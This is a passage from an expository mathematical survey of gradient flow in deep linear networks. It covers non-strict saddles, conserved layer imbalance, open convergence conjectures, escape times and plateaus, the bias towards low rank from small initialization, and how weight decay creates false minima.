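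Bah and colleagues conjecture the same for a larger class of networks. They assume only that XXᵀ has full rank, which allows narrow hidden layers and targets with repeated singular values. Their theorem from the previous section shows that almost every start leads to a best approximation of some rank k, but it does not determine k, which may depend on the start. For the target diag(3, 2, 1) and three layers with two units in each hidden layer, the theorem leaves three possible final losses, 0.5, 2.5 and 7. They conjecture that almost every start leads to 0.5.

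Bah and colleagues also solved the flow numerically for networks with up to 20 layers. From random Gaussian weights, the product approached the best approximation of the largest possible rank. This is weak evidence, because a limited number of runs can miss a small set of starting weights that lead to a saddle. Rounding errors can also hide convergence to a saddle. When they started two-layer networks exactly on paths that lead to the all-zero saddle, the computed weights approached it, then drifted away and slowly converged to a global minimum.

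### What the conserved imbalance excludes

The conjecture has a short proof for the all-zero point. The flow conserves the imbalance, so only balanced weights can converge to this point, and the set of balanced weights has volume zero. The proof doesn't use the Hessian, so it works at any depth.

In the chain xyz, the conserved quantities are x² − y² and y² − z². The flow can reach the origin only if |x| = |y| = |z| at the start, which gives eight half-lines. On the four where xyz is positive, the weights go to the global minimum. On the other four, their common size s obeys

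ds/dt = −s²(1 + s³),

and s falls to zero roughly like 1/t. The stable set of the origin thus consists of the origin and four half-lines in three-dimensional space.

The same argument covers many other saddles. Since ‖W_i‖² − ‖W_j‖² is constant for any two layers, the flow can converge to a point where both layers are zero only if their norms were equal at the start. The starting weights that satisfy this equation form a set of volume zero. In a chain of single weights, every saddle has at least two zero weights, so the conjecture holds for chains of any length.

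With matrices, we can count ranks instead. In a three-layer network, W_2 and W_3 both have rank k at a non-strict saddle whose product has rank k. The imbalance between them,

D_2 = W_3ᵀW_3 − W_2W_2ᵀ,

then has rank at most 2k. Let d_2 be the width of the second hidden layer, so that D_2 is a d_2 × d_2 matrix. From almost every start, its rank is the smaller of d_2 and the total number of units in the two neighbouring layers. That total is always greater than 2k, because k is below the smallest width r. If d_2 is also greater than 2k, almost no start has an imbalance that fits such a saddle.

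Since k is at most r − 1, this proves the conjecture for three-layer networks with d_2 ≥ 2r − 1, under the data assumptions of the classification in the previous section. Every three-layer network with r = 1 meets this width condition. For diag(3, 2, 1) with two units in each hidden layer, the count excludes a final loss of 7 but not 2.5. Widening the second hidden layer to three units also excludes 2.5, although the lowest possible loss is still 0.5.

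With two units, D_2 is a 2 × 2 matrix, so requiring its rank to be at most 2 excludes no starts. The signs of its eigenvalues still exclude some. At a saddle that keeps only the component 3, D_2 is a difference of two rank-one matrices, so its eigenvalues cannot both be positive or both be negative, and the same is true of D_1. But the starts for which D_1 and D_2 each have one positive and one negative eigenvalue have positive volume, and every such pair (D_1, D_2) occurs at some non-strict saddle with loss 2.5.

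For example, when D_1 = D_2 = diag(1, −1), the matching saddle has three layers of rank one, each with squared norm about 2.37. In the second hidden layer, the output direction of W_2 and the input direction of W_3 are about 25 degrees apart. This angle makes the imbalance nonzero in both hidden dimensions even though each layer has rank one. The conservation law therefore allows the flow to end at such a saddle, and only a closer study of the motion can show whether it does so from a set of starting points with positive volume.

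### Networks with a one-neuron layer

If some layer has a single neuron, the product matrix has rank at most one, and for balanced weights one can determine the limit of gradient flow from every starting point. Eftekhari (2020), in *Training Linear Neural Networks*, identified conditions under which gradient flow trains such a network despite its non-strict saddles, and bounded the training time. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *On Non-local Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks*, described the limit for every balanced starting point, including those that lead to saddles.

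When XXᵀ = I, a short calculation gives the limits. Write the product as W = s u vᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and s > 0, and let a = uᵀMv measure how well W is aligned with the target M. The equation for the product of balanced layers becomes

ds/dt = N s^{2−2/N}(a − s),

du/dt = s^{1−2/N}(Mv − au),

dv/dt = s^{1−2/N}(Mᵀu − av).

The factor s^{1−2/N} in the last two equations changes how fast u and v move, but not the path they follow. Apart from its speed, the stacked unit vector (u, v)/√2 follows Oja's flow for one neuron, with the symmetric matrix that has M and Mᵀ as its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of this matrix are ±σ_i, and possibly some zeros, where the σ_i are the singular values of M.

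The formula for Oja's flow then gives the limit. The flow reaches the global minimum exactly when the start has a component along the top eigenvector, which means that

u_1ᵀu + v_1ᵀv ≠ 0,

where u_1 and v_1 are the top singular vectors of M. If this sum is zero, the flow keeps the next component for which the corresponding sum is not zero. For M = diag(3, 2, 1), the sums are simply the entries of u + v.

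| First nonzero entry of u + v | Component kept | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 2.5 |
| second | 2 | 5 |
| third | 1 | 6.5 |
| none, so v = −u | none | 7 |

The depth N does not appear in the table. Even if the start points away from the target, so that a is negative, W usually recovers by shrinking, turning, and growing again. The starts from which it does not recover have volume zero among the matrices of rank one, unless the input and the output both have size one. In that case u and v are just signs, and half of the balanced starts fail, as in the toy example ½(xy − 1)².

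Depth does affect the speed. Near the global minimum, the error shrinks exponentially at the rate σ_1^{1−2/N}(σ_1 − σ_2), which is about 1.44 for three layers and the target diag(3, 2, 1). While s is small, a network with three or more layers moves slowly, at a rate set by a power of s. If v = −u in this example, s falls exponentially with two layers but like t⁻³ with three. Chen, Lin and Zhang likewise find that convergence to a global minimum ranges from polynomial to exponential.

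These results do not prove the overfitting conjecture for networks with a one-neuron layer, because the set of balanced weights has volume zero in weight space. For such networks with three layers, the rank count above proves the conjecture.

### Blowing up a saddle

The arguments so far depend on conserved quantities, which a general loss does not have. In *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (2026), Achour and colleagues use the higher-order terms of the loss instead. They describe a point near the saddle by its distance r from the saddle and its direction u, a point on the unit sphere. If the loss first changes at order q, then near the saddle

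L ≈ L_0 + r^q p(u),

where L_0 is the loss at the saddle and p is the leading polynomial restricted to the sphere. In these coordinates the flow is approximately

dr/dt = −q r^{q−1}p(u), du/dt = −r^{q−2}∇p(u).

Both right-hand sides contain the factor r^{q−2}, which brings the motion almost to a halt near a non-strict saddle. Dividing by it changes the speed along each path but not the path itself, and leaves

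dr/dτ = −q r p(u), du/dτ = −∇p(u).

These equations are still defined at r = 0, where a sphere of directions replaces the saddle and u follows the gradient flow of p on that sphere. The rest points on the sphere are the critical directions of p, and ordinary second-order analysis works again at each of them.

If p is negative at a critical direction, r grows there and the flow leaves the saddle. If p is zero or positive, r does not grow to first order, so the flow has to turn away from that direction, which it does if the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue there. Achour and colleagues call a saddle weakly strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every critical direction with p ≥ 0. Every rest point on the sphere then has a direction of exponential growth, so the argument for strict saddles applies to it.

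A weakly strict saddle is tamed if its critical directions are isolated, in which case there are finitely many. Near the saddle, u eventually stays close to the set of critical directions, and if these are isolated, it must stay close to a single one. Without this condition, the proof does not rule out that u keeps drifting along a continuous family of critical directions.

Their theorem shows that, for any set of tamed weakly strict saddles of a smooth loss, the starting points from which gradient flow converges to one of these saddles have volume zero. If the loss is analytic and the saddles form a compact connected component of the critical points, the starting points from which the flow comes arbitrarily close to that component also have volume zero.

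In the chain xyz, q = 3 and p = −xyz, which has 14 critical directions on the sphere:

- At the four diagonal directions with xyz > 0, p is about −0.19 and r grows.
- At the four with xyz < 0, p is about 0.19 and has a maximum. Here r shrinks, but u turns away unless it points exactly along the diagonal, so only the four half-lines found earlier lead to the origin.
- At the six directions along the axes, p is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so u can turn away from these too.

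The origin is therefore a tamed weakly strict saddle. Adding x⁴ to the loss breaks the conservation of x² − y² but does not change p, so the theorem still shows that gradient flow from almost every starting point avoids the origin.

### What the blow-up method covers in linear networks

Achour and colleagues state that a saddle of a linear network is weakly strict whenever the number of zero layers equals the order q at which the loss first changes. This would include the all-zero point of any network with XYᵀ ≠ 0. Under this condition, the leading polynomial p is linear in each zero layer, so the trace of its second derivatives is zero. At a critical direction with p ≥ 0, the trace of the Hessian of p is then zero or negative, so the Hessian either has a negative eigenvalue or is zero.

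The proof does not rule out the second case, which occurs for a chain of four weights, where p = −wxyz. In the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), p and all its first and second derivatives are zero, so the all-zero point is not weakly strict. The statement needs the extra condition that the Hessian of p is nonzero at every critical direction where p = 0.

This mistake does not matter for gradient flow. Every saddle the statement refers to has at least two zero layers, so the conserved difference between their norms already rules it out.

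The theorem also requires tameness and therefore does not apply at the all-zero point of a network that has two or more units in a hidden layer. Rotating these units into one another turns one critical direction into a continuous family, so the critical directions at that point are not isolated.

The method also does not cover the saddles that the imbalance leaves open. Suppose a non-strict saddle keeps at least one component of the target. Rescaling a layer changes that component and raises the loss at second order, so the Hessian is not zero and q = 2. The Hessian also has no negative eigenvalue, so p is nonnegative even in the direction where it is smallest. It therefore gives no descent direction, and the saddle is not weakly strict. The saddles with loss 2.5 in the diag(3, 2, 1) example are of this kind. A proof along these lines would first have to separate the directions in which the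 Hessian is zero and then blow up only those.

### The conjecture without tameness

Achour and colleagues conjecture that tameness is unnecessary. Under their conjecture, if the loss is analytic and a compact connected component of its critical points consists of weakly strict saddles, then gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to that component only from a set of starting points with volume zero.

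For gradient flow paths that converge to a single fixed saddle, this follows from a theorem that Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved in 2000. If a gradient flow path of an analytic function converges to a point, its direction of approach also converges. The direction u therefore has one limit, which is a critical direction, and countably many small balls cover all the critical directions. The open part of the conjecture concerns continuous families of saddles, where each saddle's stable set has volume zero but their uncountable union might not.

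The conjecture's second sentence, about losses on a compact space, as printed covers any compact set of critical points. This is false because such a set can consist of minima. For example, if the loss is height on a sphere, gradient flow from almost every starting point converges to the lowest point. The sentence presumably refers only to weakly strict saddles.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the overfitting conjecture, because the saddles that keep a component are not weakly strict.

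### Claims that go further than the proofs

In their 2025 conference abstract *A Network Perspective on Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini write that a deep linear network "almost always converges to a global optimum", without giving a proof or reference. They note that the flow can slow down near non-strict saddles, but do not discuss whether it can converge to one.

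Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, write that earlier work "basically showed" convergence to global minima from almost all starting points under suitable conditions on the dimensions. Three of the four authors also wrote the paper that contains the rank-k theorem, but that paper proves convergence to a global minimum only for two layers. The 2026 paper's introduction cites no newer proof for deeper networks. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a general proof or a refutation of either the overfitting conjecture or the conjecture about weakly strict saddles.

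The abstract's claim is correct for two-layer networks, for chains of single weights, and for three-layer networks whose second hidden layer has at least 2r − 1 units. For a three-layer network with two units in each hidden layer and the target diag(3, 2, 1), it is still possible that gradient flow converges to a loss of 2.5 from a set of starting points with positive volume.

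## How long the flow stays near a saddle

A flow that never converges to a saddle can still stay near one for an arbitrarily long time, as the section on strict saddles showed. For some kinds of initialization, this time can be calculated. As the initial weights shrink, it grows slowly if two layers start small and much faster if three or more do.

### A staircase in two layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer flow for a special class of starts. Suppose that XXᵀ = I and that the layers start aligned with the singular vectors of the target M. Each component of M then has a hidden direction to itself, the components never mix, and each follows the toy flow with its own strength s as the target. If the incoming and outgoing weights of a component are equal, its strength a in the product obeys

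da/dt = 2a(s − a).

It follows that the ratio a/(s − a) grows exactly like e^{2st}, which gives

a(t) = s e^{2st}/(e^{2st} − 1 + s/a_0),

where a_0 is the initial strength. The component reaches half its final strength when the ratio equals 1, at time

t = (1/2s) ln(s/a_0 − 1).

For M = diag(3, 2, 1) and three hidden units, the half-times are:

| Component | a_0 = 10⁻⁴ | a_0 = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
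| 3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |

Each component takes about 2.2/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its full strength, whatever a_0 is. A smaller a_0 therefore lengthens the waits but not the rises, and the loss curve turns into a staircase with levels at 7, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The first three levels are the losses at the saddles that keep none, one and two of the strongest components. With a_0 = 10⁻⁴ the steps are still rounded because the first two rises overlap, and the loss is already 2.1 at t = 2. With a_0 = 10⁻¹² the loss is 2.47 at t = 5.9, so the curve has a plateau near 2.5.

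The time the flow stays near the saddle at the origin depends on the strength of a component. But when Oja's flow starts from a unit vector, the time it stays near a saddle depends on an eigenvalue gap.

Random initial weights are not aligned with M, so the components compete for the hidden units. Saxe and colleagues' formula was still a reasonable approximation when they simulated a network with 32 orthogonal inputs and 1,000 outputs, starting from small random weights. It also fitted a network with tanh activations on the same task, though they expect the fit to depend on the problem.

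### Logarithmic and power-law waits

In a balanced chain of three weights, all equal to w, the flow is

dw/dt = w²(s − w³).

While w is small, the right-hand side is close to sw², so 1/w falls at the constant rate s. In a three-layer chain that starts at w = 0.01, 1/w must fall from 100 to about 1. For s = 1, the product of the weights reaches ½ after about 99 time units, compared with 4.6 for a two-layer chain with the same initial weights.

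The difference lies in how the speed depends on w. With two layers the speed is proportional to w, so w grows exponentially, and a start ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the wait. With three layers the speed is proportional to w², and a start ten times smaller multiplies the wait by about ten. In general, for N ≥ 3 layers the wait is about

1/((N − 2) s w_0^{N−2}),

where w_0 is the initial size of each weight. The table gives the time at which the product reaches ½ for s = 1.

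| Layers | w_0 = 0.1 | w_0 = 0.01 | w_0 = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Depth appears to slow learning much less if we fix the initial product instead of the individual weights. For a product of 0.001, each weight is 0.1 in a three-layer chain and 0.93 in a 100-layer chain. The product reaches ½ after 9.1 time units in the three-layer chain and 8.9 in the 100-layer chain. Gradient descent needs smaller steps in deeper networks, roughly in proportion to 1/N for depth N, but Saxe and colleagues show that the number of steps tends to a finite limit as depth grows. They trained linear networks with up to 100 layers of neurons on images of handwritten digits, starting from aligned weights with an initial product of 0.001, and the learning time levelled off with depth.

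### From saddle to saddle

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, study initial weights that are not aligned with the target. They draw Gaussian weights, scale them all by α, and let α tend to zero while the layer widths stay fixed. The flow then starts near the saddle at the origin, and the time it takes to leave grows like log(1/α) with two layers and like α^{−(N−2)} with N > 2 layers, as in the chains.

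Their theorem describes how the path leaves the origin when the gradient ∇ℓ(0) has a unique largest singular value. If time is measured from the escape time, the path converges, as α → 0, to the path of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. For small α, the full network therefore leaves the origin almost as if it had only one hidden unit per layer, then comes close to a critical point at which every layer has rank one.

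This is proved with probability 1 for two and three layers, but only with probability at least ½ for four or more. The difficulty is to show that the flow does not get stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. Near the origin, the loss differs from its value at the origin by, to leading order, the inner product of ∇ℓ(0) with W_N···W_1, which changes sign when we flip the sign of one layer. Half of the starts therefore have a loss below that of the origin, and since the loss never rises, they cannot converge to the origin or to any saddle with the same loss.

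Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the flow then leaves the rank-one saddle along the path of a network with two units per layer, approaches a saddle of rank two, and continues in this way until it reaches a global minimum. In one of their simulations, a four-layer network of width 100 learned a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three from some of its entries, and the loss plateaued three times.

A proof faces two obstacles. First, the random start guarantees that the flow leaves the origin in a generic direction, but the flow might still arrive at the next saddle along an exceptional direction that delays or prevents the expected escape. Second, with three or more layers, the second saddle has a more complicated shape than the origin because its Hessian is not zero. The nonzero Hessian is also why the blow-up method of the previous section fails at these saddles.

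Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give similar results for products of the form W = UUᵀ, where U is square and the loss is any smooth convex function f of W. They prove that in the first phase, W follows a rank-one path from every small start with a large enough component along the top eigenvector of −∇f(0), provided the top eigenvalue is unique and positive. For each later phase, their proof assumes that the flow reaches the next critical point with some component along the steepest escape direction. For three or more layers, they prove the first phase for balanced starts in which the product is a small multiple of the identity.

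We can verify the whole sequence for the aligned starts of Saxe and colleagues. As a_0 → 0, the half-times for strengths 3, 2 and 1 approach 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2 of ln(1/a_0). At any fixed multiple of ln(1/a_0) between two of these fractions, the product converges to the matrix that keeps exactly the components already learned. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists two other settings with proofs, diagonal linear networks and some two-layer networks under assumptions on the data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the sequence over all of training as an open problem for deeper networks.

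The flow can also change a good deal on the first plateau without any visible change in the loss. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) track the classification accuracy of networks trained from very small weights. A classifier's choice depends only on which output is largest, so accuracy can rise sharply while the product is still close to zero. It often falls again before the loss moves. In two-layer networks, the tiny product first ranks the classes as the full target matrix does, but then the strongest component outgrows the others and determines the ranking. Accuracy recovers only when the weaker components are learned. Gusev and colleagues prove that in one artificial task the accuracy goes to 100%, falls to 0 and returns to 100%. For three or more layers, their proof relies on the first-escape theorem of Jacot and colleagues.

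### Why small starts favour low rank

In ordinary regression with XXᵀ invertible, the data essentially determine the best product, and the saddles affect only the order in which the network learns its components. Small initial weights matter more when many matrices reach zero loss, as in matrix completion, where the loss compares W with a target on only some entries. A flow that moves through saddles of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on then stops at the first rank where it reaches a global minimum.

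Li and colleagues turn this into an explicit procedure called greedy low-rank learning. It minimises the loss over matrices of rank one, starting near zero. If the result is not a global minimum, it adds a small new column to U in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, minimises again at rank two, and repeats.

They use the equivalence to refute a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. In the counterexample, the loss fixes six entries of a 4 × 4 matrix, two at 1 and four at 100. A rank-two matrix with nuclear norm 400 fits these entries, and so does a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002. The flow converges to the rank-one matrix as the initial weights shrink to zero. This result is a theorem because its proof needs only the first phase.

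Jacot and colleagues tested the effect on 30 × 30 matrices of rank one, training the network on 20% of the entries. When training started from small weights, the error on the remaining entries approached zero. When it started from large weights, the learned matrix had almost full rank, and its predictions were about as bad as predicting zero everywhere, or worse.

The procedure is greedy and need not find the lowest possible rank. A loss restricted to rank-one matrices can have false minima, as in the earlier example of the weighted quadratic loss. If the flow approaches one of these, it moves on to rank two even though a better rank-one matrix exists.

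Extra layers make the preference for low rank stronger. Take the target diag(3, 2, 1) and aligned layers with initial weights of 0.01. When the component with target strength 3 is halfway there, the component with target strength 2 has reached 0.09 in a two-layer network but only about 0.00003 in a three-layer one. A two-layer network would need initial weights of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to keep the second component that small. Li and colleagues show that the unwanted part left after the first phase scales as the initial product raised to a power below 1 with two layers, and in direct proportion to the initial product with three or more. They conclude that deeper networks show the preference at initial weight sizes used in practice. The three-layer network takes longer to learn, however, at about 33, 50 and 99 time units for the three components.

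### Waits that grow exponentially

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) give a worst-case example for general smooth losses in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. They construct a function of d variables whose size and derivatives grow at most polynomially with d. When gradient descent on this function starts at a uniformly random point of the cube [−1, 1]^d, with probability one it stays a fixed distance away from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d.

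On this function, gradient descent passes d strict saddles in turn. Each takes longer to leave than the last, because while one coordinate grows and moves the path away from a saddle, the coordinates needed for later escapes shrink. Suppose the growing coordinate grows at rate 1, the coordinates needed later shrink at rate 2, and all of them start at size δ. The first escape takes time T = ln(1/δ). By then the second coordinate has shrunk to δ³, so the second escape takes 3T. The third takes 9T and the tenth 19,683T.

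This does not happen in the aligned linear networks above, where the weaker components keep growing while the stronger ones finish, so the total wait is about as long as the wait for the weakest component alone. The theorem of Du and colleagues therefore shows that strict saddles alone do not guarantee a short training time, but not that linear networks are slow. They also prove that small random perturbations remove the exponential delay on their function, which the section on noise discusses further.

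Linear networks also have an exponential lower bound, though for a very narrow architecture. Shamir's *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) considers a loss that depends on the product of k scalar weights. It proves that, from standard random starts and under mild conditions on the loss, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with k.

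A rough calculation shows why such chains are slow. The average logarithm of the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is about −0.64, so the product of 20 such weights typically has size about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The derivative of the loss with respect to any one weight contains the product of all the others, so it is tiny too, even if no single weight is especially small. Shamir also found slow training in experiments where the weights are matrices.

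### Wide networks that start far from saddles

Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that if the hidden layers are wide enough, gradient descent from the usual random Gaussian weights converges to a global minimum at an exponential rate with high probability. The required width grows linearly with depth, up to logarithmic factors, and also depends on the output dimension and on the rank and condition number of the data. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy does not grow with depth. Together with Shamir's theorem, this shows that depth by itself does not cause the exponential delay.

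Jacot and colleagues measure how far a random start is from the nearest saddle and the nearest global minimum. They give each initial weight variance w^{−γ}, where w is now the hidden width. As the network gets wider, a start with γ below 1 gets closer to the nearest minimum and farther from the nearest saddle. With γ above 1, the start approaches a saddle and stays a fixed distance from the minima.

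For three layers, the largest variance considered has γ = 2/3, which keeps the initial product from growing with the width. With this choice, making the network 1,000 times wider puts the start about 10 times closer to a minimum and about 3 times further from every saddle. The weights then need to move only a short way and the flow meets no saddle, strict or non-strict, so the open question of where the flow ends in deep networks does not arise for these starts. This covers most random starts but not all, so the result does not settle the overfitting conjecture even for wide networks.

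The wide network loses both the plateaus and the bias towards low rank. In this regime the product of its weight matrices changes almost as if training adjusted W directly, and Jacot and colleagues find no bias towards any particular minimum beyond that of ordinary regression.

### The first escape in nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, carry the waiting times over to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which are zero at zero and have a positive slope there. The network has one output and learns by gradient flow on the square loss. Its first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at scale 1. The time until it leaves the neighbourhood of the saddle is then of order

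- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- ε^{−(r−2)}/Γ if r ≥ 3,

where Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the target times the input. Γ plays the role that the strength s plays in the linear chain.

The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not the total depth. For example, in a linear chain of three weights starting from x = y = z = 0.01, the product takes about 99 time units to reach ½. If z starts at 1 instead, it takes about 4.4, close to the two-layer value. This matches the classification of saddles, since the first start is near the origin, a non-strict saddle, and the second is near (0, 0, 1), a strict saddle.

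The proof also reuses the conservation law for the imbalance. For a nonlinear activation φ the imbalance is no longer constant, but Rawal and DeWeese derive an exact formula for its rate of change. The formula contains the factor zφ′(z) − φ(z), where z is the input to a hidden unit. This factor is zero for a linear network and about −2z³/3 for tanh, which is negligible while the signals are small. They prove that the small layers grow together until the escape, so one number describes the growth of all of them.

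The experiments fit one constant for each value of r at the smallest initial scale, then use it to predict the waiting times at the other scales. The predictions agree closely with simulations, including runs on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets. The r = 4 form of the law also held for the GELU and SiLU activations.

The nonlinear network leaves the saddle more simply than a linear network with several outputs. The target may combine several nonlinear features, but with one output the correlation E[yx] is a single vector, so the network leaves the saddle along one direction. All the features that contribute to that vector start to grow together, in fixed proportions. If their contributions nearly cancel, Γ is small and the flow stays near the saddle for a long time. A staircase like the one for diag(3, 2, 1) requires a matrix of correlations with several singular values. Rawal and DeWeese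 leave networks with several outputs as an open problem.

The theory covers the flow only up to the first escape. By then the small layers have grown too large for the approximation to hold, and what the network learns next depends on parts of the target that E[yx] does not contain. The theory also does not cover activations with a kink, such as ReLU. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape in ReLU networks and again finds a bias toward low rank.

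## When a penalty turns a rank-deficient point into a minimum

Gradient flow leaves a saddle because the loss falls in some direction there, and a change to the loss can remove that direction. Practitioners routinely add weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights with λ > 0, which makes the flow shrink every weight at rate λ while it fits the data. With two layers, this penalty can lower the rank of the global minimum, but it creates no false minima. With three or more layers, it can turn non-strict saddles into false minima, and gradient flow then converges to them from a set of starting points with positive volume.

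The penalty makes convergence easier to prove. The total loss never rises, so the sum of squared weights never exceeds 2/λ times the initial loss and the path stays bounded. The loss is still a polynomial, so Łojasiewicz's theorem applies. However, the flow no longer conserves the imbalance D_j. The penalty adds −2λD_j to its rate of change, so it decays like e^{−2λt} and the weights end up balanced. The earlier arguments that used a nonzero imbalance to keep the flow away from a saddle therefore fail.

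### Two layers: a threshold at λ

For two single weights with target s > 0, the loss is

½(xy − s)² + (λ/2)(x² + y²).

At the origin, the Hessian has rows (λ, −s) and (−s, λ) and eigenvalues λ − s along (1, 1) and λ + s along (1, −1). If s is greater than λ, the origin is a strict saddle. The minima are then the two points x = y = ±√(s − λ), whereas without the penalty every point on the hyperbola xy = s is a minimum. For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the product xy at the two minima is 0.9 and the loss is 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the origin.

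If s is at most λ, the origin is the only critical point, and gradient flow converges to it from every starting point. Without the penalty, the flow avoids the origin from almost every starting point. If λ is slightly less than s, the flow still escapes the origin, but at the rate s − λ instead of s.

For matrices, the penalty on the layers acts as a penalty on the product. Among all the ways to factor a given W as W_2W_1, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖²) is the nuclear norm ‖W‖_* (the sum of the singular values), which balanced factors attain. For single numbers this is the inequality (x² + y²)/2 ≥ |xy|. Minimising the penalised loss is therefore the same as minimising

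½‖M − W‖² + λ‖W‖_*

over the products that the network can represent. The solution keeps the singular vectors of M and replaces each singular value σ_i by max(σ_i − λ, 0), an operation called soft-thresholding. With M = diag(3, 2, 1) and two hidden units, the best product is diag(2.5, 1.5, 0) for λ = 0.5 and diag(0.5, 0, 0) for λ = 2.5. In the second case the global minimum has rank one although the network could represent rank two.

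*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) credits the equivalence to Srebro and Shraibman (2005) and notes its use in matrix completion, where low rank is the aim. In the attention layers of language models, the same loss of rank may be a harmful side effect. (Noise in the updates can strengthen the pull towards low rank.)

Two layers keep no false minima because both ways down from a saddle survive the penalty. Every critical point is balanced, and each component it keeps has strength σ_j − λ. If the network drops a stronger component σ_i, rotating the kept one towards it leaves the penalty unchanged, because rotations preserve the size of the weights, and the loss changes by

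−(σ_j − λ)(σ_i − σ_j) sin²θ.

If a hidden unit is idle while the network drops a component with σ_i > λ, giving that unit incoming and outgoing weights of size ε along the component lowers the loss by (σ_i − λ)ε² to leading order. A critical point that doesn't have this defect, and doesn't keep a weaker component in place of a stronger one, has the soft-thresholded product and is a global minimum. All other critical points are strict saddles, so gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

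### Three layers: zero is always a minimum

With three layers, the loss of the chain is

½(xyz − 1)² + (λ/2)(x² + y² + z²).

Near the origin, the fit to the data improves only at third order, while the penalty grows at second order. The Hessian there is therefore λ times the identity, so the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ.

When λ = 0.1 and all three weights equal a, the loss is ½(a³ − 1)² + 0.15a². Its critical points are a = 0 and the solutions of a(1 − a³) = 0.1.

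| a | Loss | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | false minimum |
| 0.100 | 0.5005 | strict saddle |
| 0.964 | 0.145 | global minimum |

The barrier is only 0.0005 higher than the origin, but gradient flow cannot move uphill. On this line, it converges to zero from every positive start below 0.100 and to the global minimum from every start above 0.100.

The collapse also happens off the line. Let r be the root mean square of the three weights. Since xyz is at most r³, the data-fitting term increases r² at a rate of at most 2r³, while the penalty reduces it at the rate 2λr². Gradient flow therefore converges to zero from every point in the ball r < λ.

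Gradient flow can also converge to the origin from outside the ball. Without a penalty, the flow from (1, 1, −0.99) reaches a global minimum because the small imbalance between x and z keeps it from hitting the origin. With λ = 0.1, the imbalance decays, and by the time z changes sign it is so small that the weights are already inside the ball.

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study the equivalent problem for the product W. If each of the N layers is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, the smallest penalty over all factorisations of W is (λN/2) times the sum of σ_i^{2/N} over its singular values. For N = 2 this is the nuclear norm, which is convex. For N = 3 it involves σ^{2/3}, whose slope is infinite at zero. In the chain with λ = 0.1, raising the product from 0 to 0.001 reduces the fitting loss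 by 0.001 but increases the penalty by 0.0015.

Kamber and Parhi prove that the best product is unique for all targets except a set of volume zero, and they give the threshold on λ above which this product is zero. For the chain with target 1, the threshold is λ ≈ 0.397. The best product jumps from ½ to 0 there, whereas with two layers it shrinks to zero continuously. The nonzero minima remain as false minima until λ ≈ 0.472, beyond which zero is the only critical point.

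Below the threshold, the penalty also gives all the chain's global minima the same curvature. At λ = 0.1, each has Hessian eigenvalues 0.2, 0.2 and about 2.49. Without the penalty, the minima form a continuous surface on which the curvature is unbounded.

### Depth and the size of the trap

Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, analyse networks with one output, any depth and width, weight decay, and random noise on the hidden units, as in dropout. With one hidden layer, the zero network is the global minimum if the correlation between input and target is no larger than the penalty, and a saddle otherwise. With two or more hidden layers, the zero network is always a local minimum. At a global minimum, every weight matrix between two hidden layers is a multiple of a rank-one matrix with entries ±1, so the solution depends on a single number, which solves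 a polynomial equation.

The basin of attraction around zero widens with depth. In a chain of N weights with target s, the barrier lies at about a = (λ/s)^{1/(N−2)} when λ is small compared with s. For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.10 for three layers, 0.32 for four, and about 0.75 for ten.

Ziyin and colleagues conclude that standard random initialisations can start a network inside the trap when the correlation between inputs and targets is weak. In their experiments on such tasks, networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and ReLU or tanh activations got stuck at zero output, while linear regression learned something whenever there was any correlation. The accuracy of ResNet18, an image classifier, also fell to that of a trivial model under strong weight decay.

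Wide networks with a small penalty often start well outside the basin of attraction of the rank-deficient minimum. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) trains three-layer linear networks of width 1,000 by gradient descent with weight decay. These networks learn, and their regression error levels off at about ten times the penalty.

### One false minimum for each missing component

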